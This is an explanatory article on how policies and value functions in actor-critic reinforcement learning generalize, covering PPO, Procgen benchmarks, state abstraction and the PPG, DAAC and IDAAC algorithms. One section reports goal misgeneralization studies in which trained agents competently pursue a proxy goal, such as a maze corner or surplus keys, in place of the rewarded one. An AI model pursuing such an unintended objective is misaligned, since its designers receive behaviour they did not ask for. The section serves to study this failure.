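# How policies and value functions generalize differently in unfamiliar environments

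## The two learned parts of an actor-critic agent and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Many agents contain two learned functions. The policy, or actor, maps an observation to a probability for each available action. The value function, or critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current state onward if it keeps following its current policy.

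An actor-critic algorithm trains its policy and value function on the same experience, yet the two can respond differently when the environment changes. The policy may still choose sensible actions while the value estimates are far off, or the estimates may be highest in one place while the policy steers the agent towards another. This difference affects how well the agent copes with unfamiliar situations and which goal, if any, an observer should attribute to it.

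### Reward, return and value

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. The state $s_t$ is the complete description of the environment at that step, while the observation may show only part of it, such as the stretch of a game level that fits on the screen. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory tutorial, notes that formulas often use $s$ for both.

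The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting favours agents that reach their reward quickly. It also makes a position's value depend on its distance from the reward.

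A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Three quantities then describe how well that policy does:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the agent starts in $s$, first takes action $a$ regardless of $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$.

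Suppose a policy jumps or waits with equal probability, and the expected return is 8 after a jump and 6 after a wait. Then $V$ is 7, and the advantages are +1 for jumping and −1 for waiting. In another state, the expected returns might be 3 and 1. $V$ would then be 2, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage a relative measure of an action's value and $V$ an absolute measure of a state's value. An agent needs only the advantages to choose well between jumping and waiting.

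### One training cycle of PPO

The standard actor-critic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeats one cycle many times.

At the start of each cycle, the current policy runs in the environment for a fixed number of steps while the algorithm records observations, actions and rewards. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) recommends two configurations for video games. The lighter one runs 64 copies of a game in parallel for 256 steps each, which gives 16,384 steps of experience per cycle and about 1,500 cycles in a training run of 25 million steps.

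Next the critic scores the experience. For each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which compares the critic's estimate before the action with the reward plus the discounted estimate after it. If the critic's output is 6 before a jump and 7 after it, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, then $\delta_t$ is about +0.99 even though the jump earned no reward at all. A single $\delta_t$ can serve as an advantage estimate, but it leans heavily on a critic that may be wrong. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) reports that the resulting bias was prohibitively large. PPO therefore usually adds up the $\delta$ values of the following steps as well, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rests on the rewards that the agent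 in fact received, plus one value estimate where the recorded segment breaks off. Cobbe and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

The policy update comes third. Actions with a positive estimated advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right).$$

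Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far based on one batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 does not improve the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 is the score for random behaviour and 1 is the best result.

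The algorithm also trains the critic on the same batch, reducing the squared difference between the critic's estimate for each state and a target computed from the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. The critic is therefore always learning to predict the returns of a changing policy.

### Where the critic's influence ends

In this cycle, the agent never uses the critic's output to choose an action. The output affects the policy through the advantage estimates, and it also affects later experience because the updated policy collects the next batch. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that this indirect effect on exploration and data collection is important. But it only occurs during training. Once training stops, an engineer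 can delete the value output of a plain PPO agent without changing its action probabilities. The robotics paper *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) also notes that the critic is no longer needed after actor-critic training.

Some agents do use value estimates to choose actions once deployed, though plain PPO agents do not. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on text generation, observes that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO training. It proposes also using the value model to evaluate partial texts during a search over possible continuations. Other agents have no separate policy and take the action with the highest estimated $Q$. Findings about plain PPO may not apply to these systems.

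The critic can also affect the policy through the architecture. In a shared-trunk design, one stack of network layers turns the observation into a list of numbers, called features. Two small output layers take those features as input, and one produces the action probabilities while the other produces the value estimate. Training then has to combine the policy objective and the value error in a single loss, so every correction to the value estimate also changes the features the policy depends on. In a decoupled design, the policy and the value function have separate networks, as in Schulman and colleagues' robotics comparison above. Raileanu and Fergus describe sharing as the current standard practice for agents that learn from images, where it saves computation and helps the policy acquire useful features. After training, even a shared-trunk agent acts only on its policy output, and the critic's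 remaining influence is fixed in the trunk's weights.

### Procgen and its levels

Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games that Cobbe and colleagues built. In CoinRun, the player crosses a platform level to reach a coin; in Maze, a mouse looks for cheese; in Heist, a thief gathers coloured keys to reach a gem. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions.

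A program generates each level from an integer seed, which fixes details such as the layout, the backgrounds and the positions of objects. The supply of levels is practically endless, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes generalising across levels from generalising across the states within one environment. An agent can generalise well across the states within one environment but poorly across levels.

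Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard version of the games, and on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy version. Both protocols test on the full distribution of levels. The 200-level protocol has become common practice, according to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Raileanu and Fergus also follow it, training on seeds 1 to 200 and testing on any integer seed.

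Two hundred levels is a small number for this purpose. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set of the hard games from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, scoring much better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. Those agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but they scored so poorly when the levels came in random order that they had clearly learned almost nothing of general use.

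### Two kinds of shift and two kinds of failure

The Procgen protocol tests unseen-level shift, in which the test levels are new but come from the same generator as the training levels. A changed-correlation shift alters the generator itself, so that features that always occurred together in training no longer always do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) changes several Procgen games in this way. In one version of Maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere during the test.

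Unseen levels from the same generator can also break correlations. Among 200 training levels, a certain background may happen to occur mostly in short ones, and a network can learn that pattern. The pattern is an accident of the small sample, so training on more levels removes it. More levels would not separate the cheese from the corner, because the training generator always puts the cheese there. Cobbe and colleagues found 10,000 levels sufficient to close the ordinary gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 unless they stated otherwise, so a shortage of levels is unlikely to explain what those agents did.

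The agents competently went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for. They distinguish it from a failure of competence, in which an agent in a new environment gets stuck, dies or wanders about.

This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. In a game adapted from Heist, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

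Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion that compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the test environment. The first is that the path was produced by an agent pursuing some reward function. Averaging over many candidate reward functions gives the path's probability under this explanation, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$. The second is that the path was produced by a device, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal. Averaging over many such rules gives $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

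In a small grid world, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for mostly random paths. But Langosco and colleagues constructed those paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks, so the test covers only clear cases. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the games, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour matched it.

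### What "learned objective" means for each part

The actor's learned objective is the goal that best explains its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call this the behavioral objective. Several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a mouse that always ends up in the upper right corner of a maze might be seeking that corner, or it might prefer to move up and right wherever the maze allows. Only an environment in which these goals lead to different behaviour can show which one the mouse has.

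The critic's learned objective is whatever its outputs rank highest, but calling this an "objective" is already an interpretation, because a value function is by construction a prediction about the current policy. Suppose one door leads to a prize of 10, which the policy fails to get nine times in ten, and another leads to a prize of 5, which it always gets. Without discounting, an accurate critic gives the first door a value of 1 and the second a value of 5, so its ranking reflects the policy's skill as much as the worth of the prizes. With discounting, the ranking also depends on how soon the reward comes, so in a game that ends when the agent reaches its only reward, the true value is highest just before the end.

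The interpretation still has some basis. During training, a move towards a state with a higher value estimate tends to receive a positive advantage, so the peaks of the value function show where the updates push the policy. But the policy does not always end up heading for those peaks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found an actor and a critic that had learned different objectives.

Whichever theory of desire we use, if an agent's wants are in one of its learned parts, it matters whether its behaviour follows the policy's objective or the value function's when the two disagree. In plain PPO, the policy alone chooses each action, but we need further evidence to tell which part better predicts what the agent will do in an untested environment.

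## Why predicting value and choosing actions need different information

An actor and a critic trained on the same levels can generalise differently because choosing actions and predicting value require different information about those levels. Raileanu and Fergus illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. The goal is always to the right, and the player gets a reward of 10 for reaching it and nothing otherwise.

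### Two openings in Ninja

Both levels open on equivalent scenes. The player, the bombs and the platform are in matching positions, and only the background and the wall colours differ. Moving right is the best action in both. But a standard PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus used, the two openings have the values

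$$V_1 = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_2 = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

Neither opening shows where its level ends. A critic that used only the positions of the player, the bombs and the platform would have to give both scenes the same estimate. If both levels were equally common, its squared error would be lowest at an estimate of about 9.64, which is 0.125 away from each true value. To remove that error, the critic has to recognise the level. One level has a black background and the other a blue one, so the critic can learn to output a higher value for black. The critic of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels did rate the shorter level's opening higher. On a new level, the background colour doesn't help the critic predict value, because it has no effect on how far away the goal is.

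The policy doesn't need this information, since moving right is correct against either background. But PPO's training doesn't prevent a policy network from also using the background, and with only 200 levels to learn from, it may well do so.

If a critic identifies levels by their appearance, its value estimates for opening scenes should vary widely when there are few training levels, and less when there are more levels than the network can memorise. Raileanu and Fergus measured this variation across 200 levels that all the compared agents had trained on. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the variation generally shrank as the number of training levels grew. Raileanu and Fergus chose these games because the effect is most apparent there, so the measurement does not show how common the effect is across the benchmark.

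### Offsets that change values and leave choices alone

The Ninja example is close to a general fact about action values. Take any state $s$ and add the same amount $b(s)$ to the value of every action in it:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + b(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V'(s) = V(s) + b(s), \qquad A'(s,a) = A(s,a).$$

Adding the same offset $b(s)$ to the value of every action in a state changes the state's value by $b(s)$ but leaves the advantages and the best action the same. The two jump-or-wait states in the previous section, with values of 7 and 2, differ by an offset of −5. An accurate critic has to capture the offset in every state, but a policy can ignore it. In a game, the offset includes anything that helps or harms the agent equally whichever action it takes next, such as a bonus it is already going to receive or a difficult passage near the end of the level.

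Strictly speaking, the 26 extra steps to the goal in the second Ninja level multiply every action value by $0.999^{26}$, or about 0.974, rather than adding to it. Multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the actions, and with a discount factor this close to 1, the advantages barely change. For example, if standing still at the start only wastes one step, its advantage is about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The values at the start of the two levels differ by 0.25, roughly a thousand times the difference between these advantages.

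Raileanu and Fergus computed the true value of each opening and the true advantage of doing nothing there, assuming an optimal policy. The values differed, but the advantages were approximately equal. The trained agent's estimates followed the same pattern.

### How much error a choice can absorb

An offset is an error or difference common to all actions. A choice can also survive errors that differ from one action to the next, provided they are small enough. Let $Q^*$ be the action values under an optimal policy. The action gap in a state is the difference between the best action's value and the second-best action's value:

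$$g(s) = Q^*(s,a_{\text{best}}) - Q^*(s,a_{\text{second}}).$$

Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the true values of the best and second-best actions in state $s$. If every estimated action value is off by less than $g(s)/2$, the best action still has the highest estimate. For example, if jumping has a true value of 8 and waiting has a true value of 6, the gap is 2. Errors smaller than 1 keep the estimate for jumping above 7 and the estimate for waiting below 7. Reducing the errors further does not change which action has the highest estimate in that state.

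Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this condition to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from correct. His theorem covers agents that choose between two actions by taking the one with the higher estimated value. It assumes that small gaps are rare. More precisely, the probability that a state has a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^{\zeta}$ for some constants $c$ and $\zeta$. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated action values, the reward lost by acting on those estimates is at most a constant times

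$$\varepsilon^{\,1+\zeta}.$$

Halving the error halves the bound at $\zeta = 0$ and cuts it to a quarter at $\zeta = 1$.

Farahmand illustrated the effect with a random walk along a chain of 500 states, using a discount factor of 0.95. He solved it with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Over $k$ rounds, the value error shrank roughly in proportion to $0.95^{k}$ and the performance loss in proportion to $0.95^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

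How much error this tolerates depends on the reward scheme. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares several schemes for the same task at a discount of 0.95. It reports an action gap of about 0.0024 when the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, and about 0.0485 when it is penalised for every step on the way. Ninja gives a reward only at the goal, and if one wasted step is the smallest possible mistake, its action gap at the start is about 0.01. To meet the half-gap condition, errors that vary between actions would therefore have to stay below 0.005. A critic that cannot recognise the level is off by 0.125, which is 25 times that limit. The best action still ranks first because this error shifts all the action values in the same direction by almost the same amount. The half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary for a correct choice, and in Ninja this shared shift explains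 why the agent can choose correctly even when its value predictions are wrong.

A large gap between action values does not guarantee easy learning either. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether low discount factors hurt performance because they make the gaps small, or because they make the gaps small relative to the values. The second test added rewards that raised every action value by 100. The results supported neither hypothesis, and the paper suggests instead that the problem comes from gaps that differ greatly in size from state to state.

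### Which states a function can treat as the same

A more systematic way to compare policies and value functions is to identify which states each can treat as identical without losing the information it needs. A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and an agent using it sees only the group. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one abstraction as finer than another if any two states grouped together by the first are also grouped together by the second. A finer abstraction makes more distinctions and so carries more information.

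The standard ordering comes from Li, Walsh and Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the usual mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises the five kinds of abstraction and what happens when an algorithm works only with the groups. Planning here means computing a policy from a known model of the environment, and Q-learning means estimating action values from experience.

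| What states in one group must share | Policy found by planning | Policy found by Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to other groups | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under the optimal policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, though the value estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

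The requirements in the table get weaker from top to bottom. Li and colleagues proved that any abstraction that satisfies one requirement also satisfies all the ones below it, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts. The two Ninja openings can share a group only under the last requirement. The first four all preserve the value of the best action in some form, so they must separate openings with values of 9.76 and 9.51.

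Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an abstraction needs more features to preserve action values than to preserve the best action. Each state consists of a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. An abstraction needs X, Y and the colour to preserve the optimal action values, X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and just X to preserve the best action without its value. The second abstraction can omit the colour because colour only affects the cost of an action that is never the best one. In larger versions of the world, where the colour and the counter can take more values, the first abstraction grows and the other two stay the same size. Walsh and colleagues also cite earlier work indicating that value functions may not transfer widely because they depend critically on the size of the problem.

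Although X is enough to express the best policy in the grid world (the table's last row), an algorithm that plans with X alone arrives at a worse one. When a group contains states with very different values, the algorithm gets misleading estimates of what each action leads to. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from values, may still succeed. So an agent can need less information to act well than to work out how to act well. This is a reason to train a policy alongside a critic with access to richer features, even though the finished agent doesn't use the critic.

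### Shrinking the actor

If choosing actions takes less information than predicting value, the actor might work with a smaller network than the critic. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2021) tested this by varying the sizes of the actor and critic separately.

Mysore and colleagues began with a simple problem that has a known solution. The agent observes the difference between a target number and its current number, and it acts by adding some amount to the current number. The ideal action is to add exactly the observed difference, which a single artificial neuron can do. When the actor and the critic had one neuron each, none of the five algorithms they tried learned the task. When they kept the one-neuron actor but gave the critic two layers of 16 neurons, training succeeded consistently. The earlier failures therefore happened because the critic was too small.

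They then ran up to four algorithms on each of eight harder tasks, including simulated robots and simple video games. For each combination, they searched for the smallest size at which an actor and critic of equal size still reached a target score, with a tolerance of 10%. They then kept the critic at that size and shrank only the actor. The matched pair had failed at the next smaller size, so if an actor of that size or less succeeds with the larger critic, the critic was probably what had failed before.

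The actor could shrink in 20 of the 23 combinations. The largest reduction was 98.6%, from 4,867 actor weights to 67, for a PPO agent playing Pong. Mysore and colleagues report an average reduction of 77%, although the 23 results in their table average closer to 73%. One of the three combinations where the actor could not shrink was PPO on a pendulum task. Three other algorithms worked on that task with an actor 88% smaller, so the possible reduction depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

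Mysore and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the critic has to model both how the environment behaves and how that behaviour leads to reward, while the actor only has to move towards actions that the critic rates highly. Their results fit this explanation. In one robot-arm task, the accuracy of the critic's value predictions clearly depended on the critic's size but hardly on the actor's.

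The experiments provide less evidence about unfamiliar environments. Mysore and colleagues measured performance only on the tasks that the agents had trained on. The agents also received compact descriptions of the situation, such as joint angles or the position of the ball, so the actor did not have to extract these from an image. The number of weights in a network is also only a rough guide to the information it uses, because a small actor could still respond to a misleading cue that a large one ignores.

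### A lock that displays its code

The five abstractions leave out one possibility that matters for PPO. None of them preserves the state value $V$ and nothing else.

Suppose a door has ten buttons and a screen that shows which one opens it. Pressing the right button earns a reward of 10, pressing any other earns nothing, and either way the episode ends. An agent that reads the screen correctly always gets 10, so the value of its starting state is 10 whichever button is correct. A critic could therefore predict that value perfectly by always outputting 10, without using the screen, but a policy that ignored the screen would open the door only one time in ten.

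Here only the actor needs the detail. An abstraction that preserves only $V$ would put all ten versions of the door in one group, while one that preserves the best action would need ten groups. In Ninja, the best action allows one group but the value requires two, so neither abstraction is finer than the other in general. More ordinary tasks can work like the lock. Two mazes seen from above may have equally long routes to the exit but require opposite first turns, so they have the same value but different best actions.

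In the lock, the critic can ignore the screen only if the policy is equally good with every code. Early in training, the policy might find the right button 80% of the time for one code and 10% of the time for another. The values are then 8 and 1, so an accurate critic has to read the screen. The critic can also be wrong after training. If one of the ten codes never appeared in training and the policy presses buttons at random when it does appear, the true value is 1, but a critic that learned to output a constant still outputs 10.

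This reversal cannot happen with action values. In the lock, $Q$ is 10 for the button on the screen and 0 for the rest, so anyone who can compute $Q$ also knows the code. In general, the action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal, so an accurate $Q^*$ always contains enough information for an optimal policy. It usually contains more, such as the distance to the goal in Ninja. For a policy that is still learning, the action with the highest $Q$ is the best next action if the agent follows its current policy afterwards.

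This distinction affects how much the small-actor results show about PPO. Fifteen of the 23 combinations used algorithms whose critics estimate $Q$, which in theory requires at least as much information as the policy does. Only the eight PPO results are relevant to $V$. The actor shrank by 68% to 99% in six of them and did not shrink in the other two. For these tasks, predicting $V$ often required the larger network, although this is not guaranteed in general.

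Advantages identify the best action, as action values do, but leave out the offset $b(s)$. Raileanu and Fergus used this in their algorithm DAAC, which trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. They say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why this improves generalisation.

Whether $V$ or the policy needs more information therefore depends on the task, and no theorem answers the question for actor-critic agents in general. Even in Ninja, the asymmetry comes from particular features of the game and the training set-up. Without discounting, both openings would be worth 10 to an agent that always finishes. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would be worth about 2.9 and 0.8, and recognising the level would improve the critic's predictions much more. If the whole level fitted on the screen, a critic could judge the distance to the goal from the layout. It would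 still use more information than the policy, but that information would carry over to new levels, unlike a background colour.

Raileanu and Fergus expect their methods to help most in tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, has a goal to reach and faces episodes of varying length, such as navigating different layouts. Several Procgen games fit that description closely, so the benchmark is well suited to finding policies that generalise better than value functions.

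## What happens when actor and critic get separate networks

When the actor and critic share a trunk, the value error and the policy objective train the same features, so the policy can also use anything the critic uses to recognise a level. Separate networks would prevent this. Researchers first tried them on Procgen for a different reason, to make agents learn from less experience, and the simplest version failed.

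### Phasic Policy Gradient

In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues compared PPO with a shared trunk to PPO with two separate networks. The separate networks trained so badly that Cobbe and colleagues called sharing critical in Procgen. According to Raileanu and Fergus, the learning curves from this comparison show no progress on many of the games. Separate networks often work well when the agent receives a compact description of its situation, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the difficulty came from learning from images. In a later experiment, however, Garcin and colleagues found that separation alone improved PPO's scores on both training and test levels.

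Sharing a network also has drawbacks. Progress on the policy objective can undo progress on the value objective, and vice versa, no matter how the single loss weights them. The policy and value function must train on the same data for the same number of passes.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) lets the policy use features learned from value prediction, but limits when the policy learns them by alternating between two training phases. It has a policy network and a separate value network. The policy network also has an auxiliary value head, which is used only to improve the policy's features and never to score experience.

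The policy phase consists of 32 PPO cycles. With the published settings, each cycle collects 65,536 steps of experience, then makes one pass over them to train the policy network and one to train the value network. The algorithm also stores the observations and their value targets.

The auxiliary phase makes six passes over the roughly 2.1 million stored steps. The value network trains further on its targets, while the policy network minimises

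$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

The first term is the error of the auxiliary value head. Training the policy network's features to predict value like this is called value distillation. The second term penalises changes in the action probabilities since the start of the phase, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so that the features can change while the agent's behaviour stays nearly constant.

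Over one full round, the policy objective trains on each recorded step once and the value network trains on it seven times. This imbalance reflects one of the paper's main findings, that value training tolerates much more data reuse than policy training. Plain PPO did best with three passes over each batch, but when Cobbe and colleagues varied only the policy's passes in PPG, one pass was almost always optimal or close to it. Additional auxiliary passes helped until about the sixth. The researchers concluded that PPO benefits from its extra passes because they give the critic more training.

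Performance also suffered when value distillation came too often, probably because each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little. Cobbe and colleagues built a version with a single network, in which the value error could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version, so most of the benefit came from controlling when the value error could change the policy's features, not from having a second set of weights.

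PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. But Cobbe and colleagues designed it for learning speed and evaluated it only on the training distribution, so their results did not show whether it would also do better on unseen levels.

### DAAC: predicting advantages instead of values

Raileanu and Fergus attributed the failure of plain separation to the policy objective, which gives an image-processing network a sparse and noisy training signal. The value error gives a denser and steadier signal, and a policy network trained without it struggles to learn useful features. They therefore also trained the policy network to predict the advantage, to provide a similar signal without rewarding the network for memorising the length of each level. The advantage is nearly the same in the two Ninja openings, although the values differ.

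Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), uses two networks. The policy network has one output for the action probabilities and another, the advantage head, for the advantage of a given action. It maximises

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(A_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\hat A_t\right)^2\right].$$

$J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective. $S_\pi$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its action probabilities so that the agent keeps exploring. The last term penalises errors in the advantage head, with a weight $\alpha_a$ of 0.25 in the Procgen experiments.

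The value network learns to predict the discounted reward that the agent goes on to collect before the episode ends. If $\hat V_t$ stands for that reward, the loss is

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat V_t - V_\phi(s_t)\right)^2\right].$$

DAAC uses the value network's estimates to compute $\hat A_t$, which is used to train the policy network, both in the clipped objective and as the target for the advantage head. The critic therefore still influences which actions become more probable, but the value error never changes the policy network's weights directly. In a search over settings, one pass per batch for the policy network and nine for the value network worked best, which agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' earlier findings on data reuse.

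### IDAAC: hiding the order of events

The second algorithm, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), adds a term to the policy network's training loss. When the end of a level isn't on screen, the network can only infer how many steps remain from details specific to that level. IDAAC discourages the network from encoding such details by making it hard to tell from its features which of two observations came first.

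It does this with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and outputs a probability $D$ that the first observation came before the second. It trains to get the order right. Meanwhile the policy network's feature layers train to minimise

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D).$$

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when $D$ is one half, meaning the discriminator assigns equal probability to both orders. If it assigns 90% probability to one order, the loss is about 1.20, whether or not that order is correct. Training either the discriminator or the policy network leaves the other's weights fixed. The full objective is $J_{\text{IDAAC}} = J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$, with $\alpha_i$ set to 0.001 for Procgen.

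Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the number of remaining steps will not help in every task. For example, an agent that should take more risks when time is running out needs some of the information that this loss removes.

### Scores on training levels and on unseen levels

Raileanu and Fergus compared the algorithms under the 200-level protocol. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 10 runs of each algorithm's score, combined across all 16 games and scaled so that PPO is 100.

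| Algorithm | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

UCB-DrAC, the best earlier method, which trains on altered copies of the images, scored 118.9 on training levels and 139.7 on test levels.

The paper claims that DAAC and IDAAC outperform all other methods on both training and test levels, but its results support this only for the test levels, because PPG is ahead by about 12 points on the training levels. The adversarial loss added 1.4 points to DAAC's test score, a small gain given standard deviations of about 6, so the combined scores provide little evidence that it helps.

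The results for individual games are more mixed than the totals. IDAAC has the higher mean test score in 11 games and PPG in five. PPG's clearest win is StarPilot, a shooting game, where it scored 47.2 on unseen levels against 36.4 for DAAC and 37.0 for IDAAC. PPG scored only slightly higher on StarPilot's training levels, at 49.6, so there was little overfitting for DAAC and IDAAC to prevent. In Climber, PPG and IDAAC both scored 10.2 on the training levels, but on unseen levels IDAAC scored 8.3 and PPG scored 2.8, half of PPO's score.

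IDAAC's overall lead comes mostly from BigFish and Plunder. It scored 5 times as much as PPO in BigFish and about 4.5 times as much in Plunder, while PPG scored roughly 3 times as much as PPO in each. As a percentage of PPO's mean test score in each game, IDAAC's score averages about 176% across all 16 games and PPG's about 150%, which differs somewhat from the paper's own totals. Without BigFish and Plunder, the averages are 134% and 131%, so the two algorithms generalised about equally well on average across the other 14 games, though each did better in different games.

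PPG's results appear to conflict with the claim that value prediction harms the policy's features. PPG trains its policy network on value targets, yet it did better on unseen levels than every method except DAAC and IDAAC. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied batches that PPG uses for value distillation.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested their algorithms outside Procgen, on three simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A video played behind each scene, and the test used videos the agent had not seen in training. DAAC and IDAAC outperformed PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC on these tasks as well.

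### What the two ablations rule out

Unlike PPO, DAAC has a separate value network, trains it for more passes, and predicts advantages. To find out which of these changes matter, Raileanu and Fergus removed them one at a time and ran each variant five times per game.

Decoupled Value Actor-Critic (DVAC) keeps DAAC's separate, more heavily trained value network but replaces the policy network's advantage head with a value head. It did worse than DAAC, so a better critic and less interference between the two objectives can't account for all of DAAC's improvement.

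Advantage Actor-Critic (AAC) keeps the advantage head but puts everything in one network, as in PPO. The policy, value estimate and advantage estimate then share the same features. AAC also did worse than DAAC, so adding advantage prediction is not enough if the value error still shapes the policy's features.

DAAC did substantially better than both variants in most games and about as well in CaveFlyer and Maze. It also did better on the training levels, so part of its lead on unseen levels may come from learning the games better rather than from overfitting less.

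Like PPG, DVAC has a separate critic and a policy network with a value head. The main difference is that DVAC trains the value head continually on small batches, while PPG trains it occasionally on large batches while keeping the policy from changing. DVAC's weaker results may therefore be due to how it does value distillation, so they don't show that value distillation is harmful in general.

The ablations also omit the most direct test of the advantage head, which is DAAC without it. Raileanu and Fergus relied on the PPG paper's report that separating the networks alone fails. If separation alone can work, the head may be unnecessary, and Garcin and colleagues found that advantage prediction made no noticeable difference to performance.

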